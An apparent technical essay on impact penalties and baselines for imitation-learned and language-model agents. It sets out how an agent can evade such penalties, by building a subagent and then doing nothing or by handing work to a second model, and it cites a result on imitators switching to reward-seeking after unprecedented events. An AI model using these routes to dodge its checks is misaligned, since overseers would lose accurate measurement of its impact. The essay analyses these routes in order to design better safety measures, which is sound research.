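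Refusals cause a different error. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes asking GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model said it would not infect people with tumours to speed up the research. If a model that never wastes a step similarly refuses to break the vase, its attainable total for C is 0 before the vase breaks and 10 afterwards. If all changes are counted, the breakage then scores 29 instead of 20, because the model's earlier refusal is treated as an inability that the breakage removes. Counting only losses avoids this error.

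Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't yet cover most language-model agents. They analysed planning and reinforcement learning, and say they don't see how to apply the theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states. A web shop is probably closer to such an environment than to Pac-Man. The theorem also counts settings without accounting for how likely people are to use each one. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that such theorems make substantial assumptions about the decisions an agent faces.

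Thorstad objects more broadly that even if power would help agents achieve many goals, it doesn't follow that they will pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank. He adds that many arguments that agents will pursue what is useful to them assume that artificial agents have goals and optimise them, which may not be obvious. His objection is a serious problem for using the theorem to predict what a language model will do, but less serious for an impact measure, which requires only that the lost options would have been useful for many goals.

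The main difficulty with this approach may be the number of runs. Comparing two states using 30 goals, with ten attempts at each, would take 600 runs of the model to measure one action. The score would also depend on how the prompts are worded. Everitt and colleagues' results with encouragement suggest that more insistent prompts might change it.

### The people who come afterwards

On AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked Turner why AUP measures the robot's loss when a vase breaks, since the harm seems to be that the owner can no longer use the vase. Turner replied that a large part of the reason is practical. Designers know which actions the robot can take, but it is hard to specify everything a person can do.

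He also gave a partial defence, arguing that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do what they want, there is a limit to how much worse off they can be. But this assumes that the robot's achievements are a good guide to their value for people. Turner's counterexample was a robot that might be able to drink more coffee per minute than a person.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, measure the effect on others directly. In their main set-up, an agent finishes its task and other agents then act in the same environment. The first agent doesn't know exactly who they will be or what they will want, but it has a set of possible value functions $V$, each with a probability $P(V)$. When it finishes in state $s'$, its reward is

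$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2\, F(s')$$

The first term is the agent's ordinary reward, and $F$ measures how well placed the others are. The *caring coefficients* α₁ and α₂ set the weights of these two terms. At earlier steps, the agent receives only the first term.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared three versions of $F$ in a gridworld where several agents take turns playing with a doll. Each step reduces an agent's reward by 1, so where the first agent leaves the doll affects the other agents' rewards.

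| $F(s')$ | What it measures | Where the first agent leaves the doll |
|---|---|---|
| $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$ | The average outcome for others | Closer to most of the agents |
| $\min_V V(s')$ | The worst outcome for anyone | Where the furthest agent has the shortest walk |
| $\sum_V P(V)\min\{V(s'), V(s_0)\}$ | Losses compared with the starting state $s_0$ | Where it was |

In the last version, improvements earn nothing, and moving the doll would have made one agent worse off. This version is the closest of the three to an impact penalty. The other two can also encourage an agent to help people, which goes beyond avoiding side effects.

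Without its baseline filter and with a discount factor of 1, the future-task method is a special case of the average version. In this special case, every $V$ describes what the agent itself could achieve by acting optimally. *Be Considerate* allows the value functions to be non-optimal and to belong to other agents with different abilities.

#### A missing key and a garden

The largest experiment used Craft-World, a gridworld based on Minecraft. Two agents each have to make a box, for which they need wood, a hammer and a key to the factory. There is only one key, and if the first agent doesn't care about the second, it leaves with it. A perfect planner in the first agent's position would still have the key and everything it gives access to, so a measure of the first agent's own options would show little harm.

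When both agents act at the same time, the second agent follows a fixed routine, and only the first one learns. The rewards depend on α₂ as follows, with α₁ set to 1:

| Value of α₂ | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

By returning the key, the first agent loses 1 and spares the second a loss of 90, so the behaviour changes at 1/90, or about 0.011. Above 1, the first agent lets the other take the key first and waits for it to come back. This shifts the loss from one agent to the other without reducing the total.

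When the agents acted one after the other, a high α₂ led the first agent to carry extra materials to the factory for the second. It sometimes made large sacrifices to save the other agent an equal or smaller effort.

Another example shows that someone has to decide whose losses count. The shortest route to an exit crosses a garden, and the garden's owner loses 20 whenever anyone walks through it. With no weight on the owner, the first agent crosses the garden. With a weight of 1, it goes around. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 on a fence, which also forces a third agent to take the longer route.

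#### Assessing a clone through other people

In the experiments, the agent trained on the modified reward. For a clone, we can leave out $r_1$ and use the change in $F$ as a measurement.

Suppose a person will use the room after the robot. They are equally likely to want to put flowers in the vase or to sit down and read, and either activity has a value of 10. $F$ is then 10 if the vase is whole, wherever the robot has stopped, and 5 if the vase is broken. Breaking the vase lowers $F$ by 5, and walking to B doesn't change it. Measuring this person's abilities therefore avoids AUP's mistake of ranking the careful walker below a vase-breaker.

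The person need not be a perfect planner either. If they never use vases, breaking one does them no harm, which is a reasonable result if nobody else cares about it. Using the clone's own values failed because the clone's behaviour determined both the damage and how much the damage counted. Here, how much it counts depends on somebody else's plans. The clone would again determine both if it could change those plans, for instance by persuading the visitor that flowers are a waste of money.

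The method also assumes that agents take turns. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that real agents usually don't, though a household robot that works while everyone is out may come close. Because the modified reward counts the consequences for others only when the agent finishes, it can give the agent a reason never to finish. A clone has no such incentive, but one that kept walking would never receive a score, so the person measuring it would have to choose a stopping time.

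Realistic value functions are also difficult to find. The paper mentions observation, simulation and crowdsourcing as possible sources, but doesn't try to find any. Even with good estimates, different people's values may be on different scales. Empathetic Q-learning, an earlier method, estimates another agent's value by calculating what the learning agent would receive if the two swapped places. This is easier, but it assumes that both agents want at least some of the same things.

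### With the AI on and with it off

Turner's *non-obstruction* condition also concerns people's abilities, but it doesn't average them. For each goal $P$ in some set $S$, let pol(P) be the policy that a person would follow in pursuit of that goal. An AI with policy $\pi_{AI}$ is non-obstructive if

$$V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{on} \mid \pi_{AI}) \;\ge\; V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{off} \mid \pi_{AI}) \quad \text{for every } P \in S$$

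Switching the AI on must not leave people less able to achieve any of the goals in the set. This condition assumes that the AI has a policy, but not that it has a goal, so it applies unchanged to a clone.

Suppose $S$ contains the goals of arranging flowers and reading. The clone that always breaks the vase fails, because the value of the flower goal falls from 10 to 0. A clone that breaks it one time in ten also fails, because the expected value falls to 9. In practice one would have to allow some small decrease. If we add the goal of leaving through the door, a clone that spares the vase but stands in the doorway fails too. It would fail even if it made reading more pleasant, because a gain for one goal can't compensate for a loss for another.

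The condition can also detect some kinds of manipulation. Suppose people ask an AI which shoes to buy, and they all end up with blue ones whatever they wanted at first. For most of their original preferences, they would have done better without the AI. This comparison works because we fix the goal beforehand and then calculate how well the person achieves it. Asking people afterwards whether they liked their shoes would not work.

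Somebody still has to choose which goals to include in $S$. Including all conceivable goals would make the set useless, because every AI obstructs the goal that nobody should ever switch on an AI. It is also uncertain what would happen with the AI off. If people would respond by switching on a similar one, the comparison would be between two nearly identical situations. Turner suggests imagining instead what people could achieve by their own efforts over a limited period, such as a month. This is a sensible convention, but it makes the result depend on the period chosen.

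In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) analyse both non-obstruction and *shutdown instructability*, their formal property for an agent that follows its overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them. They prove that shutdown instructability implies appropriate shutdown behaviour, preserves human autonomy and avoids harm to the user. Like non-obstruction, it is a pass-or-fail requirement rather than a graded penalty. To rank two clones that both fail the non-obstruction condition, we would still have to decide how to add up the losses.

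### Which abilities to use for a clone

For a policy without a goal, the abilities measured should belong to someone whose behaviour doesn't depend on that policy. This rules out the vase-breaking clone's own values. People's abilities are suitable as long as the clone can't influence what people want, and losing them comes closest to what most of us mean by damage. If there is a usable model of the people in the room, their abilities are probably the best ones to measure.

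Without such a model, a perfect planner is a workable substitute for the people, as long as a competent successor could take over the robot. The auxiliary rewards then need to be chosen with some care, because many random rewards depend on where the robot is standing. A reward for every step on which the vase is whole would give a penalty of 10 for breaking the vase and none for walking about, but somebody has to think of the vase beforehand to write that reward.

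A prompted model that reliably follows new instructions can replace the perfect planner and may give more realistic results. It should be the model people would actually use next. If they intend to switch to a better one, the first model's failures would hide reductions in what the better model could achieve.

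## Choosing a baseline when doing nothing is not defined

Besides deciding whose abilities to measure, we need to know what those abilities would have been if the agent had done nothing. This was easy in the three-state room because the robot could stand still. Krakovna and colleagues define the no-op as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step, which would be drastic for some machines.

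### The winding road

In the winding road example, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the driving agent receives no penalty for spilling the coffee. Suppose there are three states: on the road with the coffee in the cup, on the road with the coffee spilled, and crashed. The agent can reach all three states from the first, two from the second, and only one from the third. The table shows the average change in undiscounted reachability under two baselines.

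| Outcome | Compared with a no-op, losses only | Compared with a no-op, all changes | Compared with following the road, losses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the road, coffee in the cup | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| On the road, coffee spilled | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Crashed | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

With the no-op baseline, all three outcomes get the same score if we count only losses. If we count all changes, as AUP does, the crash scores best and careful driving scores worst.

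The inaction baseline gives a better result here. If the agent had done nothing since the start of the trip, the car would still be parked with a full cup in it, so spilling the coffee would count as a loss. But this baseline requires a starting point. A gridworld episode has an obvious one, but a language model's could be the current request, the current session or the day a company installed it.

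### Five ways for a language model to do nothing

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models for side effects in office work, using 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the model took an action the user had not authorised, such as changing the wrong item. The rate was 38.8% for tasks with an ambiguous request. Even among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. The benchmark needs no baseline because each task comes with rules for checking which changes the user authorised. Without such rules, we have to say what would have happened if the model had done nothing.

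Suppose a user has two meetings on Friday, one with Sam Lee and one with Sam Ortiz. Two meetings are too many, so the user wants to cancel the one with Ortiz, but types only "cancel Sam on Friday". The booking system gives away any room that nobody has confirmed by noon. The assistant cancels one meeting and confirms the other. We measure the user's abilities by giving one point for each meeting that can still take place after noon.

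| What the model does instead | What follows by noon | Penalty for cancelling Lee (wrong): losses / all changes | Penalty for cancelling Ortiz (right): losses / all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends an empty reply | The user assumes the job is done, and both rooms go | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Refuses | The user cancels Ortiz and confirms Lee by hand | 1 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
| Asks "Which Sam?" and gets an answer | The model cancels Ortiz and confirms Lee | 1 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
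| Asks "Which Sam?" and gets no answer | Both rooms go | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Ends the session | A secretary takes over and confirms both | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Was never there | The user has only the meeting with Ortiz, and keeps it | 0 / 0 | 1 / 2 |

The last row assumes that the assistant arranged the meeting with Lee a week earlier. Cancelling that meeting then restores the world as it would have been without the assistant, so the mistake gets a perfect score and the correct action gets a penalty. This is the offsetting problem, although here the assistant isn't trying to offset anything.

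If the baseline is an empty reply, both rooms are lost, so comparing a policy against it hides the loss of one room. An empty reply may also affect the model's later behaviour. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that filling an agent's history with empty responses made it worse at later tasks with tools, although short agreeable sentences and random responses did more damage.

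Using a refusal or an answered question as the baseline gives the results most people would want, because both baselines include the finished task. In each, the user or the model has cancelled Ortiz by noon. An ordinary impact penalty doesn't need this, since the primary reward can outweigh the penalty for a change the task requires. Without a primary reward, nothing offsets the penalty for cancelling Ortiz, as in the row where the secretary takes over. The baseline therefore has to include some information about the task, or the score will count requested changes as impact.

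That departs from the original idea. In their paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues intend the baseline to represent what happens by default, not a safe course of action or a good way of achieving a goal. They add that it may not be obvious how to choose a baseline when there is no no-op action, and leave the question to later work. Asking which Sam the user means is safe, but it may not be this model's default. *Small agents should know what their tools do* tested small models on requests with an ambiguous contact, and none of the trained variants learned to ask.

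*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a related proposal by Kosoy, in which an agent can hand over to a human at every step. The baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always hands over. This makes sense as a standard of performance, and the refusal row is close to it.

For a model with a stated request, we would use the refusal baseline, because it compares the model with what the user would have managed alone. This requires predicting what the user would do, and the prediction may be wrong. The secretary baseline is a better choice if the organisation does hand unfinished requests to a secretary, and if readers of the score remember that it includes changes the user asked for. Either way, we must fix the baseline before comparing two models. Otherwise a model could look better only because its version of doing nothing has worse consequences.

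### The demonstrator as baseline

For an imitation-learned policy, another candidate baseline is what the demonstrator would have done. This seems natural for the porter's clone, because the hotel already had a porter and the manager may want to know what changes when a robot replaces him.

If the porter always takes the same action in a given situation and the clone copies him exactly, every step leads to the baseline state. The penalty is then zero under any deviation measure that gives zero for identical states, even if the porter walks into the vase every morning.

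Suppose instead that the porter breaks the vase one time in ten and that the clone does so equally often. Even this perfect copy gets a penalty if we choose their actions independently. In 9% of comparisons, the clone breaks the vase and the porter doesn't, for a relative reachability penalty of 0.633. In another 9% it is the other way round, for a penalty of 0.063, because the robot is then a step further from the state with the broken vase. The expected penalty is

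$$0.09 \times 0.633 + 0.09 \times 0.063 = 0.063$$

For each target state, the expected reachability is the same after the clone's step as after the porter's, so the signed difference averages to zero. The penalty is still nonzero because it either drops gains or adds them to the losses before averaging, so they can't cancel the losses.

With AUP, which counts all changes, this can favour a clone that always does what the porter does most often over a perfect copy. The summed change in attainable totals between the goal with a whole vase and the goal with a broken one is 20.9 in either direction. If the porter breaks the vase six times in ten, the expected change is 10.0 for a perfect copy, 12.5 for a clone that never breaks it and 8.4 for a clone that always breaks it, so the last gets the smallest penalty.

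Krakovna and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with chance events. In their example, a person walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere when the person would break the vase, and should avoid breaking it itself the rest of the time, so the baseline should not be an average over all occasions. They suggest comparing two runs with the same random seed, but it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation. In a simulated hotel, we could give the clone and the porter the same seed, and the perfect copy's penalty would fall to zero.

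Zero correctly answers the manager's question but wrongly suggests that the vase is safe. It therefore helps to report the impact of both the clone and the porter compared with a no-op. If each breaks the vase one time in ten, both score 0.120 for relative reachability, so the copying has added nothing and the porter was already a risk.

### The KL penalty measures behaviour

Developers of language models already use a baseline of this kind. When they fine-tune a model by reinforcement learning, they usually subtract a penalty for departing from a *reference model*, often the same model before this stage of training. The penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the two models' action probabilities:

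$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

This penalty measures how much the behaviour has changed, and takes no account of what anyone can still achieve, although it has a weight and a baseline like an impact penalty. Suppose the reference model ends a job by writing "Done" 99% of the time and "Finished" 1% of the time, and the new model always writes "Finished". The divergence is log 100, or 4.6, although nobody has lost anything. Suppose instead that the reference is the clone that breaks the vase one time in ten, and the new policy always breaks it. The divergence is only log 10, or 2.3, but the expected relative reachability penalty for the step, measured against a no-op, rises from 0.120 to 0.633.

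Small differences can also add up over many steps. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. A policy decides how much insulin to give, and its training reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The policy learns to give slightly less than the reference policy each time. Its actions stay close to the reference policy's, but the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

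Their remedy is to compare the situations the two policies end up in. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends in each state taking each action:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left(P_0 + \gamma P_1 + \gamma^2 P_2 + \dots\right)$$

Here $P_t$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there.

In practice, nobody can compute the divergence between two such measures exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to tell which of the two policies a state and action came from, and estimate the divergence from its output.

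In the glucose simulator, a policy's score measures the patient's health, and higher is better. The reference policy scored −72,600, and a policy trained without any penalty scored −599,000. The best KL penalty on actions gave −73,400, so it prevented the large drop but didn't improve on the reference policy. A KL penalty on occupancy measures gave −48,900, close to the −43,400 of a policy trained directly on the patient's health. These are medians of five runs with the best penalty weight for each method. A designer who couldn't measure the true reward would have to guess that weight.

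The advantage depends on whether the comparison includes actions as well as states. In a traffic simulator, penalties on states and actions together did slightly better than penalties on actions alone, but one version that compared only states did clearly worse, at −2,180 against −1,290 for the corresponding penalty on actions.

For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two approaches are equivalent because it doesn't have to act again afterward. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the approaches to differ once developers train models over long conversations or with tools. The assistant with the calendar is already such a case.

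An occupancy measure doesn't show which states are hard to leave. If somebody replaced the broken vase with a whole one of a different colour, each policy would spend the same share of time in each state as before, so the divergence would not change. But the relative reachability penalty would fall sharply if the robot could now walk back to the start. Comparing occupancy measures therefore helps detect unfamiliar outcomes, but an impact penalty is needed to distinguish damaging outcomes from harmless ones.

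### A copy is a weak guide in new situations

The KL penalty has a further weakness when the reference model is itself an imitator. Suppose the porter never breaks a vase, but the clone was trained on too few mornings to rule this out and gives it a probability of 0.5%. A new policy that also breaks the vase 0.5% of the time has zero divergence from the clone but infinite divergence from the porter, because it sometimes does something he never would.

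*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger result for an idealised imitator. The imitator assigns a weight to every program that could have produced the demonstrator's actions, and each extra bit of length halves the weight.

For any program that fits the demonstrations, there is another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then switches to maximising a given reward. Because the event has never happened, the demonstrations provide no evidence against the second program. The imitator must give this program more weight the less code the switch requires. If the switch takes 100 bits (an invented figure), a reward-seeking policy can follow that program after the event with a total divergence of at most 100 bits. This is 69 in the units used above, about the same as the total for fifteen harmless replies of "Finished".

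The bound holds however well the demonstrator behaved. More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that are still unprecedented, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They also fine-tuned Mixtral-8x7B, a language model from 2023, against its own predictions and found behaviour they described as bad but not catastrophic. Real models only approximate the idealised imitator, so the theorem is a reason for caution but can't be used to predict how they will behave.

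The same weakness would affect a demonstrator baseline for an impact penalty. On tiles where the porter never stood, the baseline requires a guess about what he would have done, and only the clone's guess is readily available. The penalty then compares the clone with itself where its behaviour is least reliable. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, which in theory avoids their problem, but nobody can yet compute it. A practical version for the clone might mark such tiles as having no baseline.

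### An agent that delegates and then does nothing

Even with a well-defined no-op, an agent may be able to arrange for something else to act while it does nothing. Stuart Armstrong makes this argument in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

An agent moves about in a gridworld with two buttons. It earns its primary reward when any robot reaches the blue one. The red button provides the only auxiliary reward, which the agent can obtain sooner the closer it stands. The agent can also assemble a second robot, the *subagent*, from parts lying nearby. Under the stepwise inaction baseline without rollouts, it can proceed as follows:

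1. It assembles the subagent without moving any further from the red button. Its quickest route to the auxiliary reward stays the same, so it incurs no penalty.
2. It programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then to pursue the primary reward freely.
3. It switches the subagent on. For those two turns the subagent can't help or hinder it, so what the agent can attain is again unchanged.
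4. From then on, the agent takes only the no-op. Its actual state is always the baseline state, and the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does.

In a more complicated world, the agent would have to program the subagent to help or hinder it just enough to keep the agent's attainable totals the same.

Inaction rollouts prevent the simplest version, because the predicted future after step 3 includes the subagent's behaviour while the agent does nothing. But the rollouts must use the same default as the baseline. If they assume some other policy, the agent can program the subagent to behave well only while the agent follows that policy. If the agent then does nothing, the subagent no longer has to behave well.

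The inaction baseline is harder to evade because the agent's later actions can't change it. Whether a subagent can help the agent evade the penalty then depends on whether the measure refers to the agent. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure, which uses variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka, doesn't, so a change in the weather counts the same whether the agent or the subagent causes it. Attainable utility does refer to the agent, because it measures what that particular agent could achieve.

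| What the penalty measures | Can a subagent evade it under the stepwise inaction baseline? | Can a subagent evade it under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Variables in the world | Yes | No |
| Losses in the agent's own abilities | Yes | No |
| Gains in the agent's own abilities | Yes | Mostly |

Gains are easier to hide than losses. In one layout, the short corridor to the blue button runs past the red button. If the agent walked down it, the agent could easily reach the red button and would incur the penalty for gains. A subagent can take the corridor instead while the agent stays the same distance from the red button. This works only if the subagent ignores the agent's orders, since otherwise the agent could gain access to the red button by shouting an order to the subagent.

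If the agent gives its only pair of legs to the subagent, however, it can no longer reach the red button itself and is penalized for that loss, unless the subagent will go there on command. AUP penalizes both gains and losses, so the subagent has to obey enough to prevent a loss but not enough to produce a gain. Armstrong concludes that subagents undermine AUP's aim of limiting power much more than relative reachability's aim of preserving options.

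He also points out that an agent can evade a penalty on its abilities without a subagent, by restricting its own future actions. For example, if it first makes itself unable to turn, it can walk past the red button without gaining the ability to press it.

#### Replies from Krakovna and Turner

In the discussion of *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, an earlier post in the same series, Victoria Krakovna answered that the stepwise baseline without rollouts misses every delayed effect, so it fails even when there is no subagent. With rollouts, she argued, the agent escapes the penalty only if the subagent never achieves any of the auxiliary rewards. The designer could prevent this by adding a reward for being in any state other than the one before the subagent existed. This would require recognising that earlier state, but not defining what counts as a subagent.

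Armstrong replied that the penalty for building the subagent has to be larger than the penalty for doing the job in some safer way, and that a subagent may be able to control its effects so finely that building it carries a smaller penalty than any other useful action. Krakovna agreed that the comparison matters. She added that building a subagent effectively replaces the stepwise baseline with an inaction baseline from then on. An agent may benefit from this in cases like the winding road, where a stepwise penalty with rollouts can apply to every turn of the wheel that prevents a crash, whereas an inaction penalty doesn't.

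A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* suggested that robust measures would need something like human rules of responsibility, which determine when parents are responsible for a vase their son has broken. Turner replied that responsibility was a red herring and that simple measures already worked in complex environments. That may be true of the side effects he and his colleagues have tested. But none of their gridworld or SafeLife experiments tested an agent that could build another agent, so their results don't answer Armstrong's argument.

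#### Models that call other models

Armstrong's agent has to build its subagent carefully and for a purpose, but a language model can call another model with one line of text, and many systems instruct it to do so. The penalty can then fail to count the damage even though no part of the system has tried to avoid a penalty.

Suppose the assistant with the calendar writes to a second model, "Please sort out Friday", and waits. The message incurs no penalty because both meetings are still possible immediately after it, and waiting incurs none because it is a no-op. The second model then cancels the meeting with Lee. The assistant's stepwise penalty is zero, although it would have been 1 if the assistant had cancelled the meeting itself (counting losses, with the secretary as baseline). A rollout to noon that includes the second model assigns the penalty of 1 to the message, but somebody has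 to predict what the second model will do.

If nobody can make that prediction, it is safer to treat all the models as one policy. "Doing nothing" then means the whole system stops, and the second model's cancellation counts when it happens. But stopping a system halfway through a job can do harm, as in the winding road example, because it may leave a meeting cancelled and its replacement unbooked. Starting the baseline from the state before the assistant received the request avoids this problem. Measuring the user's abilities also helps, because the user loses the meeting with Lee whichever model cancels it.

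In software, unlike in Armstrong's gridworld, a log of calls usually shows which model started which. The log is less useful for a script that the assistant schedules for the following morning, or for an email that persuades a colleague to cancel the meeting. Both take effect while the assistant does nothing, so unless their effects are predicted when the assistant acts, only a baseline from before its first action can count them.

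## Estimating impact for language-model agents

The calendar assistant's penalties were easy to calculate because the example had only two meetings and fixed everybody's next move in advance. An assistant in a real office has a full mailbox, a shared calendar and colleagues who react to what it does. In that setting, calculating the penalties exactly requires a list of states, a simulator for the baseline, and auxiliary value functions over text and tool calls, none of which come with a language model.

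### What the exact formulas need

Relative reachability averages over every state. An inbox of 30 emails, each read or unread and archived or not, has about 10¹⁸ states, without counting new messages. Krakovna and colleagues propose using representative states, but a person or an algorithm would still have to decide which mailbox states are distinct enough to include.

The need for a simulator is less of a problem in tests than in real use. Many test environments for language-model agents can save and restore their state, so one can run both the agent's action and a refusal from the same point. In real use, one can't restore a user or a secretary to an earlier state, and there is no copy of the company's mailbox in which to try the refusal.

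The auxiliary values are the hardest part to estimate, because a policy for a language-model agent chooses among all possible pieces of text. In SafeLife, a network learned to approximate these values. For text, one could instead use what a prompted model achieves on each auxiliary goal. This gives a lower bound on the attainable value, because a better policy may exist. But the penalty is the difference between two attainable values, so estimating it from two lower bounds may give a result that is too high or too low.

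Random variation in the model's attempts adds another error. Suppose an action changes nothing, and the model achieves each auxiliary goal in half its attempts. With ten attempts after the action and ten after the no-op, the two success rates will differ by 0.18 on average. AUP uses absolute differences, so these errors don't cancel out when more goals are added. A thousand attempts in each case would reduce the average error to 0.018, but with 30 goals, assessing one action would then take 60,000 runs instead of 600.

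The computation required may be one reason nobody appears to have published a direct estimate of relative reachability or AUP for a language-model agent. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps AUP's sum of absolute differences but replaces the attainable totals with scores from arbitrary evaluators, so the result no longer measures what anyone can achieve.

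### Testing whether a mistake is reversible

The closest thing to a reachability calculation for language-model agents covers one target state at a time. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 mistakes, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line, that language-model agents had made on their own in three test environments. They saved the state just after each mistake and asked whether any sequence of permitted actions could correct it.

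For 57 of the mistakes, they carried out a correction and it worked. For 15, they established from the environment's code that no available operation could produce the corrected state. They could not tell whether the other 57 could be corrected. In the earlier formula's terms, this is undiscounted reachability of a single state, with the values 1, 0 and "don't know". Relative reachability would need the same answer for many other states, and for the baseline too, so it is discouraging that 44% of the answers are missing even for a single state.

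In every case where Dokme and colleagues could determine exactly when correction became impossible, it was at the mistaken action itself. This supports assessing each action as the agent takes it, since an assessment at the end of the task would come too late to prevent these losses.

The results also show that estimates of reachability depend on whose abilities we measure. Twelve models tried to continue from the saved states, sometimes with a description of the mistake and a plan for repairing it. Of the 57 mistakes with a known correction, there were 12 that no model repaired, even with the plan. If we had measured reachability by these models' abilities, those 12 would have looked permanent.

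In one of the environments, a set of multi-step tool-calling tasks, the models corrected the mistake in only 10 of 228 runs without help, and in 70 when given a plan. These counts include only mistakes with a known correction. Anyone estimating impact from prompted models would therefore have to specify how much help the prompt gives.

This test also requires someone to identify the mistake first. The selection procedure compared each agent's changes with a reference solution to the task, so the test measures how lasting a known error is but can't show that an unfamiliar change was harmful.

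### Effective empowerment

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) uses recorded text to estimate how much an agent's actions influence what happens later. This method requires neither a list of states nor a simulator.

Empowerment in its original form is the largest possible *mutual information* between an agent's actions and its future states. Mutual information measures how much better one can predict the future state after learning the action, usually in bits. One bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely outcomes. *Effective empowerment* leaves out "the largest possible" and uses the actions that the policy actually takes:

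$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\big[I(a_t; s_* \mid s_t)\big], \qquad I(a_t; s_* \mid s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(s_* \mid s_t, a_t)}{P(s_* \mid s_t)}\right]$$

Here $s_*$ is a state a random number of steps after $s_t$. The discount factor γ sets the average number of steps, which is nine when γ is 0.9. The outer average is over the states the policy visits.

The definition uses no reward or goal, so it applies to the porter's clone unchanged. Suppose we look only one step ahead from A in the three-state room. A clone that goes to B (goal, vase whole) 90% of the time and otherwise to C (goal, vase broken) has an effective empowerment of 0.47 bits. A clone that chooses between them with equal probability has 1 bit. A clone that always breaks the vase has 0 bits, and so does one that never breaks it, because in both cases we can predict the next state without knowing the action.

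As with the clone's own values, the score reflects how much the behaviour varies, not how much damage it does.

Song and colleagues partly avoid this by giving the agent many different goals when collecting its runs. The estimator never uses the goals, but they make the agent act differently in the same state. Suppose a language model controls the robot, and each prompt asks it to be in A, B or C with equal probability. Its one-step effective empowerment is then 1.58 bits in A and 0 in C, which it can't leave. With varied prompts, the estimate therefore reflects the loss of options after the vase breaks. A clone that ignores its prompt would still score 0 in both states.

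#### From influence to ability

Song and colleagues propose the measure as an indicator of general ability. To support this, they adapt an earlier theorem to show that, under certain assumptions, an agent with high effective empowerment must collect a high average reward over random tasks.

The proof assumes that, in the long run, the agent's state does not depend on where it started or what it did, which excludes irreversible impacts such as a vase that stays broken. It also assumes that the agent picks action sequences more often the more reward they bring. So although one can calculate effective empowerment without any goal, the theorem that connects it with ability assumes an agent that pursues rewards, if imperfectly.

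#### The contrastive estimator

In a small world, one can estimate these probabilities by counting how often each action led to each later state. With text, counting breaks down, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state but look like two different ones. Song and colleagues built an estimator called EELMA for this case, which works as follows:

1. A pretrained language model turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists.
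2. A network learns to pick out the observation that really came later in a run from a batch of observations, most of which come from other runs. It has only the present observation to go on.
3. The network also learns to do this with both the present observation and the action.
4. The estimate is the average amount by which knowing the action raises the score of the true later observation.

In symbols, with φ for the network that processes the present and ψ for the one that processes the future,

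$$\widehat{\mathcal{E}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(o_t, a_t)\cdot\psi(o_*) - \phi(o_t)\cdot\psi(o_*)\big]$$

After ideal training, the first score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the later observation $o_*$ is given the present observation and the action than it is overall. The second score is the same quantity calculated without the action. Their difference is the logarithm in the definition of mutual information. A limited batch and imperfect training leave some error, and some estimates for particular actions are negative, although true mutual information can't be.

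#### The check in small worlds

Song and colleagues compared the estimator with direct counts in two text-based games. One was a 5-by-5 gridworld with boxes in three arrangements. The other was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves disks of different sizes between rods and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. With four disks and three rods, the puzzle has 81 possible states. GPT-4o-mini played the gridworld and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the Tower of Hanoi, for 800 runs in all.

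The estimates ranked states in nearly the same order as the counts, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. As one would expect, the agent had very little influence when immovable boxes shut it into two squares, more when it had an open route, and more still when it had boxes it could push.

A rank correlation measures only whether the estimates are in the right order, and their sizes were less reliable. In one comparison for the Tower of Hanoi, counting gave an average of 0.295 bits and the estimator gave 0.223, but the estimate fell to 0.025 after another language model reworded all the observations. Rewording hardly changed the gridworld estimates, so the method seems to work better with coordinates than with stacks of disks. An impact penalty subtracts one value from another, so errors of this size could easily exceed the impact itself.

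Asking a language model to estimate each state's empowerment directly worked much worse. The model overestimated the values by a factor of 10 to 25, even when the prompt included the definition of empowerment and a summary of the recorded moves.
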